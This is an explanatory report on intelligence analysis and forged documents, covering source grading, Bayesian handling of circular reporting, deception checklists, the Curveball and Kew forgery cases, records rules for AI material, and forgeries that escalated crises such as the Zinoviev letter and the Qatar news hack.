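The companion directive, ICD 203, covers the analysis itself. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out nine "tradecraft standards", including rules on describing sources, expressing uncertainty and considering other explanations. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the standards date from 2007, and the director of national intelligence reapproved them in 2015 and 2023.

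Analysts must separate information, such as the fact that the clerk supplied a photograph of a memo, from assumptions, such as the belief that the ministry wrote it. The whole case for a troop movement depends on that assumption. ODNI tells analysts to state such an assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. The "verbatim text" of the Niger uranium contract depended on the same kind of assumption.

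ICD 203 also defines words for probability. "Very unlikely" means 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55%, "likely" 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. Confidence levels concern the evidence rather than the event, and analysts may not put one in the same sentence as a probability. An analyst could write that a brigade is unlikely to move, then add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is low because it depends on one photograph.

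### Grades for the source and the information

Many military and police services rate a report with a letter and a number. British naval intelligence devised this system during the Second World War, and NATO members still use versions of it. The letter grades the source, mainly on past reporting, from A (reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that nobody can yet judge. The number grades the information as 1 (confirmed by other independent sources), 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true), 4 (doubtful) or 5 (improbable), with 6 for information that nobody can judge.

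The railway clerk has sent four earlier reports on freight traffic, all correct, so his case officer grades him B, usually reliable. The memo agrees with some other information but is unconfirmed, so it gets a 3. B3 is a fair grade, but the B describes the clerk, who did not write the memo, so anyone who can leave a forged paper in his in-tray benefits from his good record.

An analyst who mistakes the liaison report for independent confirmation may raise the memo's credibility grade to 1, and later readers will see the grade without the reasoning behind it. People also find it hard to grade the source and the information separately. US Army studies in the 1960s and 1970s found that graders tended to choose matching pairs such as B2 or C3, which suggests that their opinion of the source influenced their opinion of the information. A deceiver can exploit that habit by planting a document through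 a trusted source.

### Checking a source over time

Officers keep vetting an agent for as long as he reports, a process called source validation. They compare his old reports with what they learned later, ask him questions they already know the answers to, and look for signs that another service secretly controls him.

Mulligan writes that AI could help to check agents, and cites a model that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory by tracking facial muscles, gaze, head position and tiny involuntary expressions. He expects it to do worse in the field. Even a perfect lie detector would clear the railway clerk, who found the memo at work and believes it is genuine.

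A long record of accurate reports can mislead analysts, as German intelligence found in 1944. Its agent Juan Pujol, whom the British ran as a double agent under the code name Garbo, had spent years sending Germany a mixture of truth and invention from 27 imaginary sub-agents. He warned the Germans of the Normandy landings, but a few hours too late to be useful. Three days later he reported that the landings were a diversion from the main attack near Calais. The Germans believed him and kept strong forces there for weeks. Pujol and his British handlers wrote all the sub-agents' reports by hand, without AI.

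The clerk's four correct reports about freight do little to show whether a hostile service controls him. The service could have given him that information as easily as he could have collected it himself, and with almost no harm to its own side. A report that did the ministry real damage, such as the location of a hidden depot, would be better evidence that he is not under control.

### Why two reports may be worth only one

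Probability theory can show how much the liaison report should add. In this example, the ministry has sent a brigade to the border in one of the last ten springs, so before seeing any report the analyst puts the chance of a move at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each report has a likelihood ratio, *L*: the probability of receiving it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. For two independent reports, Bayes' rule gives:

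odds after both reports = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂

The analyst judges that each report is five times as likely if the ministry plans the move as if it does not. The clerk's report raises the odds from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 5 ÷ 14, or about 36%. If the liaison report is independent, it raises the odds to 25:9, a probability of about 74%. But if the liaison service's source saw the same memo, the liaison report would be the same whether or not the ministry planned a move, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 36%. Under ICD 203, 36% is "unlikely" and 74% is "likely," so an analyst who misses the shared origin would wrongly call the move "likely."

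The 36% figure applies when the analyst knows that both reports come from one memo but not whether the memo is genuine. If she learns that the memo is a forgery, the clerk's report also loses its value and the estimate falls back to about 10%.

She will often be unable to find out whether the reports share an origin. She can then include her doubt in the calculation. Suppose that an independent source would report the trains half the time if the move were real and a tenth of the time if it were not, which gives the same ratio of five. If *d* is the chance that the liaison report merely repeats the memo, then:

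*L*₂ = (*d* + 0.5(1 − *d*)) ÷ (*d* + 0.1(1 − *d*))

| What the analyst has | Probability of the move | Term in ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 10% | Very unlikely |
| The clerk's report only | 36% | Unlikely |
| Both reports, certainly from one memo | 36% | Unlikely |
| Both reports, 50% chance of a shared origin | 43% | Unlikely |
| Both reports, 10% chance of a shared origin | 62% | Likely |
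| Both reports, certainly independent | 74% | Likely |

A one-in-ten chance of a shared origin removes almost a third of what the liaison report would otherwise add. The effect is this large because a copy always agrees with the original, while an independent source would wrongly report the trains only one time in ten. The error from treating copies as independent grows with each copy, and an analyst who made it with five reports of the same memo would arrive at a probability of 99.7%.

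These inputs are all the analyst's estimates, and another analyst might reasonably choose a ratio of three or eight. The calculation is still useful for comparing the cases, because it shows that tracing the origin of the liaison report matters more than collecting a third report of unknown origin. Separate documents are not necessarily independent, since two agents who never met are likely to make the same mistake if they read the same newspaper rumour.

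### Setting rival explanations side by side

Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA, described analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wanted to counter the habit of choosing a favourite explanation early and then collecting evidence that supports it. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, compares each with every piece of evidence in a table, and ignores evidence that fits all of them equally well. The analyst then tries to eliminate explanations, and the strongest is the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst asks how the conclusion would change if a few crucial pieces of evidence were false or deceptive.

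For the railway memo, the table on 10 April might look like this:

| Evidence | Genuine memo, move planned | Genuine memo, plan dropped | Forged for money | Planted to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and stamp match real railway orders | Fits | Fits | Fits only if the forger had samples | Fits |
| The clerk asked for no extra payment | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| A liaison service also reports the trains | Fits | Fits | Fits if it saw the same memo | Fits |
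| Satellite pictures show no extra wagons | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The liaison report barely helps distinguish between the explanations, although it may have impressed the analyst most. The missing wagons are the best evidence against a planned move. The explanation that the memo was planted fits every piece of evidence, as it usually will, because a competent deceiver tries to make the evidence fit. If the analyst only counted misfits, deception would rank first or tie for first in nearly every case.

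She therefore needs evidence that would be expensive to fake. If the railway cancelled 40 trains for paying customers, the ministry would be losing money to support the story, which would make a planted memo less likely. She also has to consider how often this ministry plants documents, which the table does not show. Heuer advised keeping deception on the list of possible explanations until a systematic search had found no evidence of it, since a good deception leaves few traces. An analyst who follows this advice has to decide when the search is complete, or she will never be able to rule deception out.

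### The deception checklists

Heuer later wrote *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010) with Randolph Pherson, another CIA veteran. The book includes four sets of questions for analysts who suspect deception, and advises asking them when, for example, a judgement depends on one crucial piece of information, or when information arrives at a critical moment and would cause a government to divert significant resources. The railway memo meets these conditions.

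The questions about motive, opportunity and means concern the possible deceiver. The ministry might want its neighbour to move troops away from another border, and it could easily reach the clerk, since it writes to the railway every day. It would also need to see whether the trick had worked, which it could do by watching the neighbour's army. Related questions concern the opponent's past practice. If the ministry has leaked false orders before, the analyst should ask whether the timing and method were similar.

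Another set of questions concerns how easily somebody could manipulate the source. The clerk has no direct knowledge of the plan and sees only the papers that reach his office. The remaining questions are about the evidence. Has anybody checked the whole chain, including the translation? Do other kinds of intelligence agree? Is anything missing that ought to be there? The last question is the most useful here because a brigade needs wagons, fuel and ramps, and analysts can look for these in the satellite pictures.

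Generative AI changes the likely answers to some of the checklist's questions more than others. One question is whether a deceiver would have to give up real secrets to make a false channel believable. This used to be a serious sacrifice, but a forger with a language model can now partly replace secrets with plausible detail that nobody outside the ministry can check. AI does not give the ministry a route to the clerk's desk, put wagons in a depot or show how its neighbour has reacted. Questions about access, physical evidence and feedback should therefore lose less of their usefulness than questions about the quality of the document.

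### What tests of these methods have found

Analysis of competing hypotheses, the best-known technique, has only weak support from experiments. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner and colleagues gave people evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa and had some of them use the method. It reduced the tendency to favour an early explanation, but only among participants without professional experience of analysis.

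In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked working intelligence analysts to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes. Analysts who had just learned Heuer's method and used it were slightly less accurate than colleagues from the same cohort who had no special method, but they were better at judging which information was useful. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging several analysts' answers cut the average error by 61%.

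These results are a good reason to doubt that filling in a table makes probability estimates more accurate. They show less about deception, since the tribe problem had no lying source. Heuer's method might still help an analyst remember that a memo could be a plant, but neither experiment measured that.

Supervisors also score finished assessments against the ICD 203 standards. Van Gelder (2019) questioned the reliability and validity of the rating scale they use, and how it treats expertise. In *Better Together*, published the same year, Marcoci and colleagues tested reliability by having 15 people use criteria based on the directive to rate 64 reports on invented problems. Individual raters agreed poorly, but averaged scores were much more consistent, and the researchers recommended at least three raters per report. Consistent scores still would not show that a report's sources were genuine,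 because an analyst can follow the directive fully when describing a forged memo.

### The NATO exercise of late 2025

One exercise tried to measure how synthetic media affects professionals who also have accurate intelligence. It was part of the Innovation Continuum, a NATO programme for trying out new technology. *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye*, from NATO's communications agency, NCIA, reports that the programme took participants from governments, industry and universities to Canada, Portugal and Türkiye. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which led the programme, highlights a demonstration of quantum-secure communication with drones.

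The known results of the deepfake test come from Reality Defender, which made the fakes and sells software to detect them. Rauschenbach's *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* describes how experienced war planners received detailed, verified reports that a fictional region posed no imminent threat. They also saw hostile AI content, including a deepfake news video. According to the article, the planners repeatedly disregarded the accurate reports and ordered military action because of the video. Rauschenbach, who runs the company's public sector business, concluded that deepfakes combined with time pressure lead to poor decisions.

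The result is plausible and worrying, but the evidence for it is thin. Rauschenbach does not say how many planners took part, how many ordered the attack or how long they had. No comparison group worked through the same scenario without the video, so nobody can tell how many would have attacked anyway. People in a war exercise may also expect a war to start. The company had an interest in a dramatic outcome, and it recommends building its kind of product into military workflows.

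Even at face value, the planners' mistake was to give the video more weight than the reports that contradicted it. A detector might have prevented this by flagging the fake, if it worked on that file. A staff officer could have prevented it without a detector by asking where the video came from and whether any other source showed the threat.

News coverage of the exercise is a small case of circular reporting. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* relies on the company's post. It adds that the planners had to tell trustworthy AI from hostile AI and were no better than anyone else at spotting deepfakes. Rauschenbach's account supports neither statement. GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026) cites Biometric Update for the finding that experienced planners are susceptible.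 A reader who found all three would have one company's account and two repetitions, each of which adds little evidence because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### When suspicion goes too far

Analysts can also be too ready to see deception. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most US agencies judged that the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate treated the attempts as "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme.

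*Case Study* explains that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and that they suited rockets better than centrifuges. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. Analysts called this a "cover story" to hide a nuclear purpose, so they counted both confirming and contradictory facts in favour of their theory. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges and concluded that Iraq's effort to make 81-millimetre rockets best explained the purchases. The case did not involve forgery or AI.

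In November 1990, US agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had successfully hidden a far more advanced programme than they had thought. The commissioners accepted that, given this history, it was reasonable in 2002 to suspect more hidden weapons. But they criticised analysts for letting the suspicion become a presumption and beginning to require proof that Iraq did not have such weapons.

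A little arithmetic shows what was wrong with the treatment of the cover story. Suppose that an analyst is 60% sure the tubes are for centrifuges and expects, with 80% probability, that Iraq will say they are for rockets. If hearing this raises her belief to 70%, then not hearing it must lower her belief to 20%, because the two results, weighted by how likely they are, have to average out at the 60% she started with:

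0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

Hardly anybody in 2002 would have taken Iraqi silence about the aluminium tubes as strong evidence of innocence, so Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets could not count as evidence that they were for centrifuges. Analysts could fairly have given that explanation little weight, since a guilty government and an innocent one would both have offered it. But the tubes also matched the rockets Iraq had declared in 1996, a physical fact that inspectors had on file, and this should have made analysts less confident that the tubes were for centrifuges.

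The CIA had made a similar mistake with a person. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him, and James Angleton, by then the agency's head of counterintelligence, believed him. Under that theory, anything Nosenko said that contradicted Golitsyn counted as evidence that Golitsyn was right. The CIA held Nosenko for more than three years, much of it in solitary confinement, before clearing him and hiring him as a consultant. Some officers on the case never accepted that he was genuine. Angleton's suspicion had served him well twenty years earlier, when he helped expose the invented Vatican reports.

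Synthetic media makes this error easier, because anyone can now object that a recording or photograph could be AI-made. A 2023 study from the Lero research centre in Ireland found that some people were dismissing real footage of the war in Ukraine as deepfakes, according to GovCon Wire. The same worry exists in the armed forces. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that officials described an information environment "much less transparent" than in the past and expected AI to make it worse. GovCon Wire also reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, fears that military and civilian leaders will lose confidence in digital information.

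In ICD 203, ODNI offers a partial remedy by asking analysts to name in advance the developments that would change their judgement. For the railway memo, loaded wagons at the border depots before 1 May would make the move much more likely, and empty depots on that date would count heavily against it. An analyst who thinks the memo is a plant should also name in advance what would change her mind. If she would treat loaded wagons as part of the trick and empty depots as proof of it, she is reasoning as the agencies did about the tubes.

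## Recalling false reports and protecting archives

Once analysts conclude that a report is false, US agencies have two main ways of telling the people who have already read it. A fabrication notice warns them that officials have judged a source to be a fabricator, while a recall formally withdraws a report. A notice does not itself withdraw the source's reports, and in 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice without a recall.

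### The notice of May 2002

The source came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group whose intelligence programme the State Department had funded. The group's Washington representatives brought him to the attention of the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose human intelligence service, Defense HUMINT, first questioned him in February 2002. In his one report on biological weapons, he claimed that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. Soon afterwards a foreign liaison service and the CIA judged him a fabricator. Defense HUMINT issued a notice about him in May, and senior policymakers learned that he was unreliable.

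Defense HUMINT did not recall the report. *Case Study* recounts that analysts were using the discredited source's information in finished intelligence again by July, and that it went into the National Intelligence Estimate in October. A claim of his also reached Colin Powell's UN speech.

Most analysts never learn a source's name, so they may not connect a warning about a person with a report on their screen. An analyst who searches a database for "mobile laboratories" will find the report but may miss the warning, which is a separate message and may not mention laboratories. Somebody who joined the team after the warning was sent would have no reason to look for it. A recall applies to the report itself, so the same search should show that it has been withdrawn.

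The US Senate Intelligence Committee returned to the case in *The Use by the Intelligence Community of Information* (2006). Parry writes in *America's Chalabi Legacy*, an opinion article that quotes the committee's findings, that five CIA assessments and the October estimate cited the man as corroborating other reporting on mobile laboratories. His false report therefore made other false reports look stronger. The committee called the agencies' use of his information "a serious error", according to the New York Times article *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*. Five Republican members signed a dissent that played down the exile group's role.

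### Curveball's reports

Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer, was the main source on mobile laboratories. A liaison service, widely identified as Germany's, questioned him and passed on the results, but did not let American officers meet him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports from him.

Assessments that relied on these reports became more certain. In December 2000 one cited "credible reporting from a single source" and added that the agencies could not confirm that Iraq had produced any biological agents. In October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three such agents. By September 2002 CIA director George Tenet was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units.

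Curveball's claims also influenced how the CIA interpreted physical evidence. In May 2003 it described two trailers captured in Iraq as probable biological weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs of the trailers and picked out components like those he had described. Because he helped identify the trailers, they were not an independent test of his story. The Iraq Survey Group later found that they had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. The CIA declared his reporting fabricated and recalled it in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

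Analysts writing the October 2002 estimate thought three other sources, with one report each, had confirmed Curveball's account. The details of one are still classified. The table shows what happened to the reporting from the other two and from Curveball. None of these cases involved AI.

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What went wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | Doubts grew from late 2002 | Recall in May 2004 |
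| Iraqi National Congress source | One | CIA and a liaison service judged him a fabricator in early 2002 | Notice in May 2002, but no recall before analysts used the report again |
| Another asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | He took back his claim in October 2003 | A new report recorded this, but nobody had recalled the old one by 2005 |

In the asylum seeker's case, a database would hold two contradictory reports, and a reader who found only the first would not know about the second.

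Automatically recalling everything a fabricator has supplied would prevent such mistakes, but it would also throw away good reporting, because some fabricators were once honest agents. The commissioners recommended a uniform requirement to "reissue or recall", which would let a service keep the good reports. It could withdraw all of a source's reports at once, check them, and reissue those it can corroborate. Checking would take longer for a source with many reports, such as Curveball.

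### What a full correction has to reach

Recalling a raw report does not correct the assessments that used it. More than a year after the CIA recalled its Niger reports, the agencies had still not corrected the uranium claim in the October 2002 estimate, according to *Niger Conclusions*.

Suppose a service discovers that the letter about missile parts, the example in the first section, is a forgery. A full correction would have to reach:

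- the photograph, translation and raw report in the service's own databases, and any copies that readers saved or printed;
- every assessment, briefing article and speech that used the report, and every later document that used those;
- each liaison service that received the claim, and any others to which it passed the claim under its own report number;
- the search indexes, summaries and language models that AI tools have built from any of this material.

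The endnotes that ODNI requires make the second task easier, because staff can search for assessments that cite the recalled report's number. They help less when the claim was used in a speech or a minister remembers it from a briefing. The third task depends on other governments, because the service cannot edit a partner's database. The service may also hesitate to explain how it discovered the forgery if that would expose another source.

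Even a reliable recall system is likely to miss an office. If 20 offices hold a version of the claim, and each independently has a 95% chance of acting on the recall, the chance that all of them do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Somebody therefore has to send the recall and also check that each office has made the correction.

AI search tools could repeat the mistake of May 2002. If an analyst asked one about Iraq's mobile laboratories, almost 100 reports from Curveball would match the question well, but the one notice saying that a numbered source is a fabricator would hardly match it. The tool could then write a fluent answer from withdrawn reporting without the warning. No such case is publicly known, but agencies can prevent it by attaching the recall notice to every indexed passage of the report and deleting any stored summaries that used it.

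A model trained on the false report is harder to correct because it contains no separate passage to withdraw. The developers may have to retrain the model or filter its answers, and they first need to know which reports they trained it on. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memo from the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), may help because it treats copies of agency records used to train AI as probable federal records. An agency cannot dispose of those copies without an approved records schedule, and NARA's general schedules do not yet cover training data.

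The safest way to correct a false report is to keep it and mark it with the date of the recall and the reason. Deleting every copy would be a mistake because officials read the report and may have acted on it, and historians need to see what they saw. The verdict on a source can also be wrong, as it was for the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko.

### What makes a record authentic

Archivists distinguish between authenticity and reliability. A record is authentic if the person or office named on it made it at the stated time and nobody has altered it since. It is reliable if readers can trust it as an account of the facts. Curveball's reports are authentic records of what Defense HUMINT sent out, but they are unreliable about Iraq. An embassy's honest note of a call from an impostor is also authentic but unreliable.

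The chain of custody is the documented sequence of people and institutions that have held a record. An archive that received a file from the ministry that created it, and has kept it ever since, can reasonably presume that the papers inside are authentic. A gap in the chain means that somebody could have tampered with the file, though it does not prove forgery. At Britain's National Archives, in Kew, the weak point was the reading room, where members of the public handle original files.

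### Forged wartime papers at Kew

Between 2000 and 2005, somebody put forged papers into genuine files on the Second World War. Three books by the historian Martin Allen relied on them. One forged letter, supposedly by the Foreign Office official John Wheeler-Bennett, proposed to "eliminate" the SS chief Heinrich Himmler once the British had captured him. Other forgeries suggested that the Duke of Windsor had passed secrets to the Germans.

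A historian wrote to the archives in October 2004 to question the documents, according to the catalogue entry for the case, The National Archives' *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records*. Staff made a limited examination and reached no firm conclusion. In June 2005 Ben Fenton, a Daily Telegraph journalist, went to Kew to see the papers after a colleague emailed him similar doubts. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Rewriting History in Great Britain*, he noticed pencil lines under some signatures, some incorrect diplomatic titles, and words such as "devastating" that did not fit the period. He also thought officials would never have put a plan to kill Himmler in writing.

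The newspaper paid a private laboratory to test five documents under the archives' supervision, and all five were forgeries. Further investigation brought the total to 29. Lewis reports in *Writer based books on forged national archive files* that the letterheads came from a laser printer and the text from just four typewriters. The forger apparently did not use AI, and the papers predate the tools that could have helped. A forger today might use a language model to catch modern vocabulary, but would still have to get the pages into the file.

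The total is slightly uncertain. Lewis places the 29 forgeries in 12 files, and the catalogue also lists laboratory-tested forgeries from 12 files. The catalogue adds six untested documents from two more files. Staff judged these likely to be forgeries because their format, dating and style resembled the others. The 29 may therefore not include these six.

Police questioned Allen, whom officials believed to be the only person to have checked out all the affected files. Prosecutors said they had enough evidence to charge him but decided against it, partly because of his poor health. Allen has denied involvement, and his lawyer said Allen had believed the papers were genuine when he quoted them. The lawyer also argued that sending documents out for testing had broken the chain of custody, because somebody could have tampered with them on the way. Tampering on the way to testing would not easily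 explain the forged papers in so many other files, but a trial would probably have had to address the argument.

In 2007 the archives moved the forgeries from their files to a separate series marked "non record material", which readers can still consult. This is a good model for correcting an archive, because the false papers no longer gain credibility from being filed with genuine ones, and anyone can check why staff rejected them. The archives also introduced regular patrols of the reading rooms and, in 2008, security cameras.

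Officials called the case a one-off. The National Archives knows of no earlier case, but the evidence in its catalogue is that the index of an official history does not mention forgeries. That shows only that nobody had reported finding any. The investigators found the 29 documents by following the references in one author's books. A forger who planted a paper and left strangers to discover it would be much harder to trace.

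Forgeries can also discredit genuine records. Lincoln Daily News (2008) reported that Fenton feared "the poisoning of the well", and the historian Antony Beevor worried that Holocaust deniers would cite the fakes to claim that authentic evidence was also forged. They were describing the liar's dividend, years before deepfakes made it a familiar problem.

Moving a forged page might no longer be enough. *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a study by Loughborough University and the University of Oxford with the UK Cabinet Office, reports that archives are experimenting with retrieval-augmented generation to help users search their records. The National Archives has looked into AI summaries of its catalogue descriptions, according to a government answer in Parliament (*National Archives*, Parallel Parliament). If someone had made such a summary while a forgery was still in its file, staff would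 have to find and correct the summary too.

Electronic records carry a different risk because no reader handles the original. An archive can hash each file on arrival to detect later changes, but the hash will not help detect a false document that was already in the ministry's system.

### Rules for records made with AI

NARA's memo of 21 August 2026 states that using an AI tool does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on what staff do with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or saving it in an agency system. An AI summary that serves as the official record of a meeting would probably qualify, as would prompts that staff save and use for official purposes, but unused search results probably would not.

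NARA writes that how long an agency must keep the material depends on what it is, and "the fact that AI was used is secondary". This is sensible for storage but unhelpful for tracing errors. Agencies may treat some AI output as an "intermediary" record, which they can destroy once they have created the next document from it. If the chatbot's answer behind the mistaken report about the Chinese ship's cargo counted as intermediary, an agency could lawfully keep the analyst's report and delete the answer that would show how the mistake arose. The memo also has no rule for marking which passages in a record came from AI.

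In Britain, a minister's written answer, *Public Sector* (Clark, 2025), confirmed that the existing code of practice on records covers government use of language models. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information, gives more detailed advice in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. It says that information officials generate with AI for work is open to requests, along with their prompts. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search them, and it should move official material to its main records system. The authority cannot refuse to release AI-generated text because it is inaccurate, but should tell the requester about any doubts about its accuracy.

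An official source could therefore release an AI summary that is wrong, with the warning in a covering letter that later readers may not see. The British rules are more useful than NARA's for tracing an error because they let people request the stored prompts. They have little effect on secret reporting, since the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Britain's intelligence services, though it does cover the Foreign Office.

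### Requests for records that never existed

AI can also burden an archive without adding anything to it. Chatbots sometimes invent catalogue numbers and document descriptions, and users then ask archivists for documents that don't exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns about this in its *Important notice*. The notice overstates the problem when it suggests that chatbots cannot say when no information exists. Current ones often do, though not consistently.

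Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some of these questions cite unique historical documents that do not exist. Sarah Falls, who runs the library's services for researchers, says it is much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist than to check a published work. The library plans to limit the time its staff spend on verification and to ask researchers to disclose when a reference came from AI. The estimate comes from a single library, and staff cannot always tell whether a person or AI wrote an email.

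ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) reports that British public authorities are receiving a growing number of AI-generated requests, some of which misquote the law. The regulator's advice also warns that such requests may cite rulings that do not exist.

Most of these inventions are mistakes rather than forgeries, but they still affect trust, because a user who cannot find a document may suspect a cover-up. The Red Cross felt it had to state that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information. An intelligence service would find this harder to say convincingly, because it does withhold records and sometimes refuses to confirm that they exist. A complete register of issued document numbers would help, since an archivist could show that a number belongs to another document or was never issued.

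### Fakes in the Epstein files

A genuine institution can also give a forgery authority by publishing it. On 23 December 2025 the US Justice Department released about 30,000 pages from its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges. They included a letter signed "J. Epstein" to Larry Nassar, a sports doctor imprisoned for sexual abuse. The letter alluded to President Trump and briefly looked like one of the strongest links yet between him and Epstein, according to Axios' *Epstein letter to Larry Nassar is fake, Justice Department says* (2025).

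The department declared the letter a fake the same day. The FBI had found that the handwriting did not appear to match Epstein's. The envelope bore a Virginia postmark from three days after his death, and the return address lacked the inmate number that the jail required on outgoing mail. The department answers to the president and had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the postmark and address support it independently of the handwriting. AI almost certainly played no part, because the letter was handwritten and the jail had flagged it to the FBI in 2019, NOTUS reported.

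The chain of custody showed that the FBI had received the letter from the jail, but not that Epstein had written it. The same release contained a July 2020 FBI request for a laboratory to compare the handwriting. Readers who found both documents would have known that investigators had doubts, but most people saw only the letter.

The December releases also contained a 12-second video that seemed to show Epstein in his cell. Moser reports in *Fake Jeffrey Epstein 'suicide' video briefly appears on DOJ website* that the clip was computer-generated and that the department later removed it. It is unclear whether generative AI made it. The Daily Beast traced it to a member of the public who had sent the FBI a YouTube link and asked whether the video was real. Mediaite's *DOJ Included Fake Epstein Suicide Video in Latest Release* shows that, after the release, the celebrity news site TMZ shared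 the clip as a "video from DOJ". DW found that AI-generated pictures supposedly showing Epstein alive spread separately on social media.

On 30 January 2026 the Department of Justice published more than three million further pages. It warned that they might include fake images, documents or videos because it had released everything the public had sent to the FBI. The warning was accurate but did not identify the fakes, so anyone embarrassed by a genuine document could cite the warning to cast doubt on it. More than 500 people had reviewed the material, mainly to decide what to withhold and to protect victims. A short label on each item giving its origin, such as "sent in by a member of the public, not verified", would have stayed with the item when others copied the file.

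## How forgeries can escalate a diplomatic or military crisis

A government in a crisis may have only hours to decide whether to act on a document that archivists could take years to mark as forged. A forgery is likely to be most dangerous when leaders have little time to check it, it confirms something they already fear, it reaches them through a channel they trust, and their response is hard to reverse. The Niger papers confirmed an existing fear and arrived through a trusted channel, but US agencies had more than a year to examine the uranium claim before the invasion of Iraq.

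### The Zinoviev letter

In October 1924 Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) sent the Foreign Office the text of a letter that its Riga station had obtained. The letter appeared to be from Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International, the Moscow-based body that directed Communist parties abroad. In it he seemed to tell British Communists to press for a treaty with the Soviet Union and to prepare for an uprising, partly by recruiting soldiers.

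Britain's first Labour government had just lost a vote in Parliament, and an election was due on 29 October. The Foreign Office sent the Soviet envoy a protest on 24 October, and the next morning the Daily Mail published the leaked letter.

SIS had assured the Foreign Office that the letter was genuine. One of its officers, Desmond Morton, cited an agent inside the British Communist Party as confirmation, but the agent's written report did not mention a letter from Moscow. Nobody has found an original. In 1999 Gill Bennett, the Foreign Office's chief historian, concluded that the letter was very probably forged by Russian exiles opposed to the Bolsheviks.

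The Conservatives won easily. Labour lost 40 seats but gained about a million votes, and most historians think it would have lost the election even without the letter. The letter had a clearer effect on diplomacy. The new ministers accepted it as genuine, and in November they abandoned Labour's treaties with the Soviet Union. But the Conservatives had opposed the treaties before they heard of the letter, so it may only have made the decision easier.

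### False quotes on Qatar's state news agency

Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, hackers planted a false report of a speech by Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, on the website of the state news agency. According to the report, he had praised Iran, called Hamas the legitimate representative of the Palestinians and doubted that President Trump would last long in office. The emir had attended a military graduation ceremony the previous day but had not given the speech, and Qatar said so within hours.

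Broadcasters in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept reporting the quotes as real. On 5 June the two countries, with Bahrain and Egypt, cut diplomatic relations with Qatar and closed their ports and airspace to it. Saudi Arabia also shut Qatar's only land border. The blockade lasted until January 2021. In July 2017 The Washington Post reported that, according to US intelligence officials, senior Emirati officials had discussed the plan the day before the hack. The Emirates denied any involvement.

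Qatar's neighbours had quarrelled with it for years over its support for Islamist movements, and three of them had withdrawn their ambassadors in 2014. The planted quotes gave them an occasion to act on that existing quarrel. The forgery needed no AI, and a better detector would have made no difference, because Qatar had denied the quotes 12 days before its neighbours acted.

### A false Macron and a false Marcos

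On the evening of 15 November 2022, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. If Russia had fired it deliberately, Poland could have asked its NATO allies for military help. That night, the Russian pranksters Vovan and Lexus called President Andrzej Duda, who believed he was speaking to Emmanuel Macron.

Duda told the false Macron that he did not blame Russia, did not want a war with it and was being extra careful. He also described his conversations that night with President Biden and NATO's secretary general. His office later said that he had become suspicious and ended the call. Poland and NATO concluded that the missile was probably a stray from Ukraine's air defences, and the call is not known to have affected that finding. The impostors learned how a NATO president saw the incident while the alliance was still deciding what to do, which would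 have been valuable to Russia's leaders if they had received it that night. Nobody has reported that the impostors used AI.

On 23 April 2024 the Philippine presidential communications office warned about a YouTube video that it said contained a deepfake of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr's voice, apparently ordering the armed forces to act against China if it attacked. The office said no such order existed. Chinese and Philippine ships had clashed repeatedly in the South China Sea, and a large exercise with US forces had begun the day before, so the order would have seemed believable.

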